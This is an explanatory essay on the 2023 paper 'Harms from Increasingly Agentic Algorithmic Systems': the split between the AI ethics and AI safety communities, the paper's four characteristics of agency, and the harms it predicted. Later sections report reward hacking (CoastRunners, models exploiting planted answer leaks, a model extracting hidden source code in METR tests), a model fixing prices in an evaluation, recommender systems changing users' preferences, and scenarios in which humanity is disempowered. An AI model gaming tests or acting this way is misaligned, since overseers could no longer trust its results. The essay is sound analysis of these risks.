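# "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems": an AI safety argument made to the AI ethics community

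## Who wrote the paper, and what divide did it address?

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" is a 2023 paper by Alan Chan, then a doctoral student in machine learning in Montreal, and 21 coauthors. It concerns AI systems that pursue goals with less and less human direction. The authors treat this "agency" as a matter of degree, based on four characteristics of a system, and argue that researchers should anticipate the harms of increasing agency before such systems are widely used. They posted the paper online on 20 February 2023, revised it on 12 May, and presented it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), held in Chicago from 12 to 15 June.

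AI safety researchers had long worried about machines escaping human control, while AI ethics researchers had long documented the harm algorithms do to people. The two communities were largely separate, and by 2023 relations between them were poor. Chan and colleagues brought a concern typical of AI safety to the leading AI ethics conference.

### The two communities

AI ethics, as used here, is the study of the harms AI systems do to people, especially marginalised groups, and of who is answerable for those harms. Chan and colleagues call the researchers around FAccT the FATE community, short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems that escape human control or that people misuse. Many people in the field think human extinction is a real possibility.

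Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the two literatures by their titles and abstracts. For AI ethics, they used 1,770 papers published since 2018 in the proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and institutes, and some individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions. Almost nobody outside AI ethics wrote about algorithmic management at work, or about people who have no way to contest a machine's decision. The safety papers dealt most often with badly specified or evaluated systems. Topics such as AI that improves itself and outsiders who tamper with the reward signals an AI agent learns from rarely appeared outside the safety papers. Opaque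 models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance were concerns in both literatures.

The comparison runs to July 2025, so it describes the fields over several years, not as they were when Chan and colleagues wrote the paper. It also classifies papers as AI ethics by where they appeared, and by that rule the Chan paper is itself a work of AI ethics.

The two communities criticized each other. Critics in AI ethics held that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom algorithms were already hurting, and that it flattered AI companies by exaggerating what their products could do. They also associated it with longtermism, the view that the interests of the many people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recount that some in AI safety dismissed ethics work as "non-technical" or as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.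 They also describe two caricatures, one in which everybody in AI safety is a committed longtermist and one in which AI ethics amounts to algorithmic fairness. The names of the fields also gave offence, because if "safety" means only avoiding extinction, it excludes the harm done to people when a machine discriminates against them.

### The quarrel of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It raised propaganda and job losses, but the last fear it listed was "loss of control of our civilization."

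The letter cited 12 works for its claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. One was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding book of AI safety. Another was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. These four rejected the campaign in a reply on 31 March, which Fox Business quotes at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as tools to tell real media from synthetic, and noted that they had made some of them first. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and directed the discussion to imaginary "powerful digital minds" instead of the exploitative practices of companies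 that were centralising power. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, wrote above the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

Reuters collected reactions the same day in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell told the agency that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that short-term and long-term risks should both be taken seriously, and that citing someone meant claiming their support only for that sentence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, did not fit either camp. She had argued in print that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, and she objected to the letter because present-day systems could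 already do so.

The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The letter called for watermarks, outside audits and liability for harm, and Gebru and her three coauthors would have objected to little of that. The two sides disagreed about who or what causes the harm. Gebru and her coauthors held that talk of digital minds wrongly attributes agency to artefacts and so excuses the people who build them.

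This bears directly on a paper with "agentic" in its title. Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that recognising agency in an algorithmic system "does not absolve or shift the human responsibility" for its harms. They explain that they use the word because machine-learning systems are not fully under human control. A reader who sided with Gebru could welcome the first statement and still distrust the second. The February version of the paper cannot have been a response to the pause letter, which came a month later. But Chan and colleagues were still editing while the argument went on, since the later version mentions AutoGPT and plug-ins for ChatGPT, both of which appeared in late March.

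A second round began on 30 May, less than two weeks before the conference. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers' *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that harms already under way needed attention too. This did not placate DAIR, which reissued its March reply. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

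### The authors and their funders

The paper lists only one affiliation for Chan: Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. Chan later joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. In AXRP's *38.1* (2024), a podcast interview from November 2024, Chan mentioned being there "for the past year", and The Org's *Alan Chan*, an entry in a commercial directory, lists October 2023 as the start date. The same entry lists Chan as a visiting student at the University of Cambridge from October 2022 to May 2023. Both versions of the paper date from that visit, which helps to explain why many of the coauthors worked at Cambridge.

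Chan's host there was David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and one of Chan's two doctoral advisers, according to *Alan Chan*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS. Krueger belongs firmly to the AI safety community. In January 2026 he published *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an essay with a headline that continues by calling all other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Lauro Langosco, another coauthor, had led a study of a standard AI safety problem, in which systems learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it competently in a new setting.

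Shalaleh Rismani came from the AI ethics side, having coauthored a taxonomy of the social harms of algorithmic systems. Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller had already published at FAccT on how organisations use explanations of machine-learning decisions. Some of the team are hard to place in either community. Micah Carroll, for example, studied whether recommender systems have an incentive to change what their users want, a question that interests both. The acknowledgements are similarly mixed and include Shahar Avin, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, and Seth Lazar, a philosopher who sat on FAccT's executive committee that June.

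Four of the 22 authors declare funding. Chan, the first author, acknowledges Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several organisations of the effective altruism movement. Yawen Duan acknowledges Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on long-term risks. Weller received funding from a British public research council and the Leverhulme Trust, and Katherine Collins from two scholarship funds. Chan's funding came from the same philanthropic network that paid for much of AI safety, a connection that a suspicious reader at FAccT could have noticed. These grants went to individuals and do not show that any funder commissioned the paper or shaped its argument.

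### Was it meant as a bridge?

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" addresses the AI ethics community and presents its subject as a continuation of that community's work. The authors never describe the paper as an attempt to reconcile AI ethics with AI safety, and they don't discuss the dispute between the two communities. The nearest thing to a stated aim is in GovAI's *Alan Chan*, a staff profile that lists "bridging AI safety and AI ethics" among Chan's interests, but it was published after the paper and does not mention it.

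Chan's own reasons for working on AI came from AI safety. In *Alan Chan*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, Chan put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2035 at over 30%, and did not think the problem of making such a system do what its overseers intend was on track to be solved by then. The profile is undated but probably comes from around 2022 or 2023, since it describes the evaluations of language models that Chan was working on at Cambridge in those years. In it, Chan proposed, among other things, measuring traits such as "non-myopia", roughly a concern with distant consequences, and keeping any model that scored above an agreed threshold out of use. The FAccT paper contains a similar idea. Long-term planning is one of its four characteristics of agency, and Chan and the coauthors suggest barring systems above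 some threshold of agency from sectors such as health care and criminal justice. A proposal that Chan had justified by the danger of misaligned general intelligence thus appeared at FAccT as a limit on what institutions may deploy.

Chan had also worked on familiar subjects in AI ethics, which makes that look less like salesmanship. According to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#94*, a podcast interview released in December 2022, Chan's earlier projects included the regulation of explainability in algorithmic systems and the effects of global exclusion in AI development.

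Chan publicly joined both sides in the summer of 2023. Chan signed the extinction statement and, as a volunteer, helped draft it and gather signatures. Krueger also had a part in it, according to the notes to an episode of the podcast For Humanity. FAccT then issued its own statement during the Chicago conference. VentureBeat contrasted it with the two earlier appeals because it dealt with current harms and with policy based on existing research. Chan, Krueger and a third coauthor, Michelle Lin, signed the FAccT statement, as did Gebru and Andrew Critch, a researcher known for work on existential risk.

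That list of names is weak evidence of a truce, because people could sign the FAccT statement without agreeing on much. The signatories welcomed calls to develop AI in the public interest, recalled that their research had long anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and urged policymakers to use existing tools. They named no law, agency or company practice and did not mention extinction, so Critch, who believed in existential risk, and Gebru, who did not, could both sign without changing their views. Chan and Krueger's signatures do show that they were willing to stand with the FAccT community in public when many people took the extinction statement as an affront to it.

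Two months later, Chan argued explicitly for common ground in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay published in *TIME* on 10 August (Brauner and Chan, 2023). Chan wrote it with Jan Brauner, who had also volunteered on the extinction statement, and they responded to the charge that the statement distracted from present harms. They traced present harms and extinction risk to the same root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is an American health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and it discriminated against Black patients because institutions had spent less on them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which they saw in Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot and in the Dutch tax authority's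 false accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of families. They argued that more capable systems built under the same conditions could marginalise humanity or wipe it out.

The second cause is the stronger half of the case because Gebru and her coauthors had already been blaming corporate conduct. The first is easier to dispute. People chose spending as the measure of need, so a critic at DAIR could blame the hospital case on careless designers and an unjust health system, rather than treat it as an early form of machines escaping control. Common causes also don't settle how to divide money and attention between present and future harms, which was much of what the two communities were fighting about. Brauner and Chan conceded that the work sometimes differs, but hoped the communities could cooperate on four remedies: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits,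 human control of critical decisions, and more public money for research on safety and social impact. Chan and colleagues had already discussed audits, tracking computing power, and democratic control of data in the FAccT paper. The overlap is good evidence that Chan saw the paper as part of the same effort, though Chan was one of 22 authors and wrote the piece with Brauner after the paper came out.

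## What does the paper mean by an increasingly agentic system?

In everyday speech, agency is the ability to act or to affect outcomes, but philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all use the word differently. Chan and colleagues therefore count a system as more agentic the more it has of their four characteristics, particularly in combination, rather than trying to draw a line between agents and everything else. Their definition applies only to algorithmic systems and leaves out consciousness, feelings and moral responsibility.

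### The four characteristics

**Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without its designers or operators spelling out how. A program that sorts a list by a fixed procedure has almost none. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, has a lot, because its designers gave it the goal of winning and left it to find the moves.

**Directness of impact** is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) illustrates a closely related property by comparing a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that carries them out.

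**Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as a high score in a game. "As if" means that an observer can judge goal-directedness from behaviour, without deciding whether the system wants anything.

**Long-term planning** covers both making decisions that depend on one another over time and making predictions far ahead. The second part is broad enough to include a climate model, which predicts decades ahead but which few people would call an agent. The proviso about combination helps here, because a climate model affects the world only when somebody acts on its output.

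Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. A researcher who uses a search engine has to type the queries, open the results, read the papers, look through their bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, then searches the internet and compiles the review without further help. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model with web access, could already do this to some extent. When a system does all this work, the researcher no longer has to decide which papers are relevant, but may also lose control over that decision.

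### Comparing systems

That comparison is easy because the researcher hands over work at every stage and takes none of it back, but others are harder. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from Chan and colleagues. The search engine is the one in the literature review. The factory robot is a welding arm that repeats a path its engineers programmed. The coding agent, typical of 2026, receives a description of a bug, works on the code for hours, and submits a fix that a programmer approves before release.

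| Characteristic | Search engine | Factory robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Low | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | High | Medium |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | Medium | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | Low | High |

The coding agent scores higher than the search engine on every characteristic, so it is more agentic. It also scores higher than the robot on three of the four. But the robot welds metal without waiting for anyone's approval, while the coding agent's work reaches the public only through a programmer. Which of them has more agency overall depends on how much weight directness gets, and Chan and colleagues give no scale for any characteristic and no weights for combining them. Their definition therefore yields only a partial order. One system ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every characteristic and higher on at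 least one, and all other pairs are unranked.

A scale alone would not solve this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions of their own: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. They give a Waymo driverless car 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools, 3 for each. The two systems score the same on goal complexity, and Claude scores higher on generality, 3 to 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these scores as "agentic profiles" and do not add them up.

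Researchers also disagree about which attributes to rate. Chan and colleagues leave out generality because they consider it useful however agentic a system is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws its list from 21 earlier works and includes the ability to coordinate with other agents, which appears in neither set of four attributes.

The ratings also depend on the task and the setting. A search engine scores low on underspecification if the task is a literature review, because the user directs each step. It scores higher if the task is to rank web pages, because nobody specifies which page to put first. If the programmer lets the coding agent release its own repairs, the agent's directness of impact rises even though the underlying model is the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise note that one model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and tools.

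This is a practical problem for the proposal to bar systems above some threshold of agency from health care and criminal justice, because a regulator could not apply a single threshold to the definition as it stands. The regulator could instead limit separate characteristics for a particular use, for instance by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription.

### Principals and agents

The definition borrows from principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about one party (the principal) delegating work to another (the agent). When an owner hires someone to build a house, the owner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder works for months, knows more about building than the owner, and may gain by using cheaper materials. The owner can say what the house should be like but cannot dictate every step.

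Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent. The system acts for people (directness of impact), towards goals that may be distant (long-term planning), by methods those people did not prescribe (underspecification). Goal-directedness comes more from AI research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects the actions expected to score best on some performance measure. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has the same structure.

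The economic model explains why Chan and colleagues expect problems even when a system has no bugs. An agent's incentives can differ from its principal's, and a machine's incentives are whatever its training rewards. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Krueger and others on algorithms that merely predict what users will like. Depending on how developers train it, such an algorithm can score well by changing users' interests instead of predicting them better. Chan and colleagues distinguish this kind of problem from a bug because the program is doing what its training rewarded.

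### Autonomy and automated decision-making

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they take to mean operating for a long time without a human operator. In their scheme, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots are "autonomous but do not have agency" because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

The intuition is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the definition well. If agency is a matter of degree, a robot with a direct impact on the world should have at least a little agency. In the table above, it even ranks higher than the search engine. Chan and colleagues give the reason that the robot's effects are confined to the intended ones, but this is not one of their four characteristics.

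They could have relied on underspecification instead, since engineers dictate the robot's movements. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, make a similar distinction with a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. It needs no human while it runs, but its programmer fixed every step beforehand. They reserve "autonomy" for machines whose actions depend on conditions they encounter while running.

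The paper also contrasts increasingly agentic systems with automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or apply policies without human intervention. AI ethics researchers had studied automated decision-making for years in courts, hospitals and public services, and Chan and colleagues call their work a continuation of that research. They see their work as differing in two ways. It emphasizes systems that receive a task without low-level instructions for carrying it out, and it focuses on systems that can act in open-ended environments over long periods, which earlier researchers had neglected because few were in public use.

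The difference in instructions is a matter of degree. A program that has learned from old cases to predict which defendants will reoffend has also found its own method, though a court decides what to do with the prediction. The difference in deployment has shrunk since 2023. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for example, examines how software developers supervise the agents they now work with.

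### The dispute over the word

When Gebru and her coauthors complained in March 2023 that talk of digital minds excuses the people who build AI, the complaint was already familiar. Johnson and Verdicchio had coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of overlooking the people who fund, design, launch and monitor an AI system. One philosopher they criticized, Andreas Matthias, had imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. He thought nobody could justly be held responsible for such an unforeseeable development. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that designers who gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

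Daniel Leufer made a related argument in 2020 on the website AI Myths. Researchers had used machine learning to analyse survey answers about which streets people found beautiful, and to edit pictures of the ugly ones. A headline on the site presented this as AI now being able to design cities, with the question of whether we should let it. Readers who know what the researchers did can ask whose tastes the survey recorded. Leufer adds that the language of agency also hides labour, such as that of the people who listen to voice assistant recordings to correct the assistants' mistakes.

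Chan and colleagues strongly agree with these warnings but draw the opposite conclusion. They hold that AI agency, in their narrow sense, is real, and that people who think it impossible will never recognise when they are giving up their own agency to machines. They quote Johnson and Verdicchio's remark that the behaviour of machines is "in the control of the humans that design them" as an example of the view that developers have full control.

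The quotation is a little unfair to Johnson and Verdicchio. They mean that designers set the range of things a machine can do, and they accept that even a designer may be unable to predict what it will do within that range. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may go anywhere on the floor but cannot climb the walls. They also describe AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer having fully specified their course of action, which is nearly the definition of underspecification. In *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018), they even grant machines a "causal agency" beside the intentional agency of humans. Both sides accept that machines do things nobody specified and that people remain responsible. They disagree about whether setting the limits of a machine's behaviour amounts to controlling it.

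Chan and colleagues have the stronger argument for today's systems. If a machine can do only a few things, knowing its limits helps its designers predict what it will do. Johnson and Verdicchio mention a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use online banking. A coding agent that can write and run programs on an internet-connected computer has far wider limits, so knowing them helps its designers much less.

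The claim about giving up our own agency is weaker. Johnson and Verdicchio end by asking who decides which tasks to delegate to machines, so they could recognize that people are giving up agency without calling the machine an agent. The four characteristics still help describe what people hand over, which may include the choice of method and the final decision as well as the task.

Whether the word misleads the public is partly an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional robots in which people tended to hold the developers morally responsible. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how companies will use the word when real systems cause harm. Critics still raise the objection. Margaryan (2025) insists in *AI is not an agent* that AI is a tool, and Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* observes that even legislation now describes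 tools as "making" consequential decisions.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, criticise Chan and colleagues and reject the idea of "increasing agency". Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that it makes no sense apart from being answerable for what one does. They conclude that agency is not a quantity a machine can have more of, and that treating it as one helps companies shift blame onto their products. They suggest asking users whether they would praise or blame an AI agent, or give it a gift and expect one in return.

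Chan and colleagues could answer that they were defining a technical term, and that the four characteristics would matter under any name. That defends the analysis well, but it is a poor reason to choose the word "agentic", since a term with fewer associations would have worked as well. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues later separated autonomy from agency, which Timaite and Castelle interpret as a way to avoid debates about intention.

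### The hiring analogy

Chan and colleagues argue that a system can have agency while humans keep the responsibility. They compare developers and companies to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison works for that limited purpose, because an employee is plainly an agent and the employer can still be liable.

However, the law of negligent hiring is narrow. The article that Chan and colleagues cite, Hickox's *Employer Liability for Negligent Hiring of Ex-Offenders* (2011), concerns people with criminal records. Employers are liable for their own carelessness in choosing an employee. *The Kobayashi Maru of Ex-Offender Employment* (2013) states the general American rule that they are liable if they knew or should have known that hiring someone would create a foreseeable risk of injury.

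The Colorado case *Raleigh v. Performance Plumbing* (2006) shows how much this leaves out. A plumbing company had hired Cory Weese without checking his driving record, which included two accidents. Driving home from work in his own truck, Weese hit two stopped cars and severely injured a woman and her son. A jury found the company 30% negligent and Weese 70%, and awarded damages for negligent hiring. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled that the award could not stand because the company owed a duty only to people whom Weese's job exposed to his driving, and the drive home was not part of the job.

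The jury's division of fault fits the analogy poorly. Chan and colleagues maintain that attributing agency to a system doesn't shift moral responsibility away from humans. But the jury put most of the fault on Weese, a responsible adult. Critics fear that when companies call their products agents, the blame will likewise fall mostly on the products.

The analogy is also weak where nobody could have foreseen the act. Chan and colleagues warn that agency may emerge without anyone designing it, and that some of its harms are still unknown. A court could reply that foreseeing the general kind of danger is enough. A company that deploys a system to find its own methods can expect some of them to be harmful, and published warnings make it harder to plead ignorance. But almost any product might go wrong somehow, and the Colorado Supreme Court also weighs how useful the defendant's conduct was and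 how burdensome precautions would have been.

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. But this generally excludes wrongs by independent contractors. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a shop clerk, who works as instructed, with an electrician, who does the job as he sees fit. An underspecified system resembles the electrician. If courts took the comparison literally, people would be less liable as systems became more agentic.

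Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies share control of a system. One company may train a model, another build a product with it, and a third use that product. The third company chose the system, as an employer chooses a worker, but may know less about its training than the developer, who did not choose where it would be used. A jury could divide the fault among them, but any share it gave to the machine would go unpaid, because a machine has no money. Chan and colleagues ask for more than individual accountability, and point to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to move fast. That helps to explain why several firms might be at fault, but not which of them should compensate the victim.

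Strict product liability, which AI Myths discusses, handles this better. It makes suppliers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and it can apply to everyone who helped make the system. A court would still have to find a defect, which could be difficult if the system had done exactly what its training rewarded.

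## Which harms did the paper predict, and have they appeared?

Chan and colleagues expected increasingly agentic systems to cause slow harms across society, weaken people's collective control over their own affairs, and cause other harms nobody had yet identified. By late 2026, AI agents were cheating on tests, and some had broken into real companies' systems. There was much less evidence on the larger predictions about power.

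### Why expect more agency?

Chan and colleagues were asking researchers who usually audit systems already in use to study systems that barely existed, so they had to show that such systems were coming. They gave five reasons, including profit, military rivalry and prestige. A system that needs less supervision is cheaper to run, and one that chooses its own methods may find better ones than people would. Their example is move 37, an apparently confusing move in AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. If one country adopts such systems for military use, it could push others into an unsafe race. Prestige matters to researchers, companies and nations. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, once said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people.

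Regulation was weak in early 2023. The EU was drafting rules that sorted AI systems by their data and use, and Britain left AI to the regulators of separate sectors, so neither dealt with agentic systems specifically. Agency may also emerge without anyone intending it. Developers train language models to predict text, but researchers had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved the models' sequential reasoning, which long tasks require.

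Chan and colleagues claimed only that more data and computing power would produce systems "appreciably more agentic" than those of 2023, even without major breakthroughs. They did not predict systems far more agentic than those already in development. They conceded several points to sceptics who expected slow progress: AI researchers had been too optimistic before, language models planned badly, and benchmarks can exaggerate progress.

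That forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious. One of the paper's newest examples was AutoGPT, a program that chained together calls to GPT-4 to pursue a goal. By 2026 Anthropic's models were working alone on single exercises for 10 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tracks the change more systematically. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5, added in August 2025, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messy ones, but the trend is clearly toward longer tasks. The training behind recent reasoning models relies heavily on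 reinforcement learning, which Chan and colleagues had already named among the techniques that improve predictably with scale, though some would call that training a breakthrough.

The sceptic could also say that such systems would fail too often for companies to deploy them. Deborah Raji and others in AI ethics had documented how often deployed AI does not work. Chan and colleagues answered that failure had rarely stopped companies from deploying AI before, and cited the same community's studies of faulty facial analysis and health algorithms. They thought hype and investment would outweigh the risk of failure.

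Another objection is that the argument is techno-deterministic. Treating AI development as inevitable would leave nobody accountable for it and ignore the social causes of harm. Chan and colleagues replied that people can campaign to ban a use of AI while also studying how to make it less harmful in case the campaign fails. They admitted that such work can make the technology seem inevitable, and recommended careful framing. Their list of drivers is a better defence because people can change profit incentives, military policy, professional rewards and regulation. Emergent agency supports this defence less well because nobody chooses it, although somebody still chooses to train and release the model.

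### Rents and recommendations

The paper calls a harm systemic if it pervades society and delayed if it appears some time after its cause. Decisions that look trivial individually can add up to serious damage. Researchers at FAccT were already familiar with such harms, having studied unfair hiring algorithms and the environmental impact of large language models.

The paper's example is rent. In 2022 ProPublica revealed that landlords were setting rents using software from RealPage, and legal experts warned that those landlords could act like a cartel. The US Justice Department later alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and included features that limited price cuts. In November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' private data to set current rents, require any private data used to train its models to be at least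 12 months old, and place the company under a court-appointed monitor.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right.

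Chan and colleagues picked a harm that prosecutors and courts came to take seriously, but it is a poor example of harm caused by agency. The software recommended rents to landlords, and the alleged damage came from pooling competitors' data. New York's legislators also focused on coordination. Their ban took effect on 15 December 2025, and RealPage challenged it in court. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) describes it as one of the first of its kind in the US. The ban covers software that performs a "coordinating function" (Foley & Lardner, *How companies can roll with NY's new algorithmic pricing rules*, 2025), and a simple program could do that.

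A closer match comes from a business evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model had engaged in price-fixing and rationalised it, despite having previously described the practice as unethical. The software fixed the prices itself, but no real customers paid them.

Chan and colleagues' other example, the incentive for recommender systems to change what their users want, is closer to AI safety. It arises when developers train a system to maximise engagement over a long period. YouTube, Meta and Spotify had already deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, but whether this incentive has changed users' preferences remains largely untested. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that measuring the problem on real platforms was an unsolved task, and that the evidence on social media's wider harms, such as political polarisation, was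 mixed. A good test would require a platform's training objectives and long records of its users' preferences, which outsiders seldom get.

### Who loses power?

Chan and colleagues use "collective disempowerment" to mean a community's loss of the ability to decide together how to govern itself. AI ethics researchers had studied how automated decisions disempower individuals, for example by subjecting them to oppressive institutions, and Chan and colleagues extended the idea to whole societies.

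In one version, all humans lose power. A community might openly let a machine make a decision, such as what taxes to levy. More gradually, separate organisations might each delegate a little more because it benefits them, while none considers the collective risk large enough to worry about. Taking the power back could then be difficult. Designers struggle to specify objectives correctly, and even a correct objective does not rule out the failure that Langosco had studied. People may also be unable to understand the system's long-term plans. Chan and colleagues connect this safety concern to democracy by borrowing Seth Lazar's argument that political authority is illegitimate if the public cannot know the reasons for its decisions, because consent then loses its moral force.

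In the other version, power concentrates in the "coding elite", the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade's term for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. Large companies already produced most large-scale machine-learning results. More agentic systems would let these companies automate work that could not be automated before, such as running a business or setting economic policy.

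*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the first version much further. Krueger is one of its six authors, although it does not cite the FAccT paper. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work, institutions can drift away from what people want without anyone deciding that they should. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

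They also explain why one institution may not be able to compensate for another's failure. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. Those people can still buy what they need, but the government that now supports them no longer relies on their work or taxes.

Chan and colleagues described how people might give power away, but said less about why institutions would then stop serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why, but it also makes agency less important. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process needs no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because individuals and institutions following their local incentives are enough. Limiting agency might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

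Kulveit and colleagues allow for the objection that people would still own property and could live on it, as retirees do. In their milder scenario, people remain wealthy but lose influence over what the economy is for. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another weakness of such scenarios is that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out.

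Nobody has yet seriously tested either version. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how complex legislation has become. These could reveal a loss of human influence, but they would not distinguish well between the two versions early on, because in both the public loses its say while the companies that sell the systems grow.

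### Cheating for a score

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system was trained on while missing what its designers wanted. The paper's example is from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The system received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. As DeepMind (2020) explains, this changed the best strategy from finishing the race to circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

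AI safety researchers had collected dozens of such cases. Chan and colleagues asked what would happen if a system in finance, health care or law did the same. They thought companies might knowingly take the risk of deploying it if other people would be harmed instead of them. They also cited evidence that larger models or longer training can cause sudden increases in reward hacking, because a more capable system finds more loopholes.

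The behaviour has since become common. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes many publicised examples since late 2024 of reasoning models exploiting their specifications. In a word-guessing experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers planted a way to find the hidden answer and had models play ten games in a row with a memory of earlier games. Three of the five models exploited it. They often took several games to discover it, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again.

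METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

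Chan and colleagues were therefore right that reward hacking would persist in more capable systems. But these cases come from tests and don't show that reward hacking has caused the "extremely negative outcomes" the paper warned of in finance, health care or law.

### Means to an end

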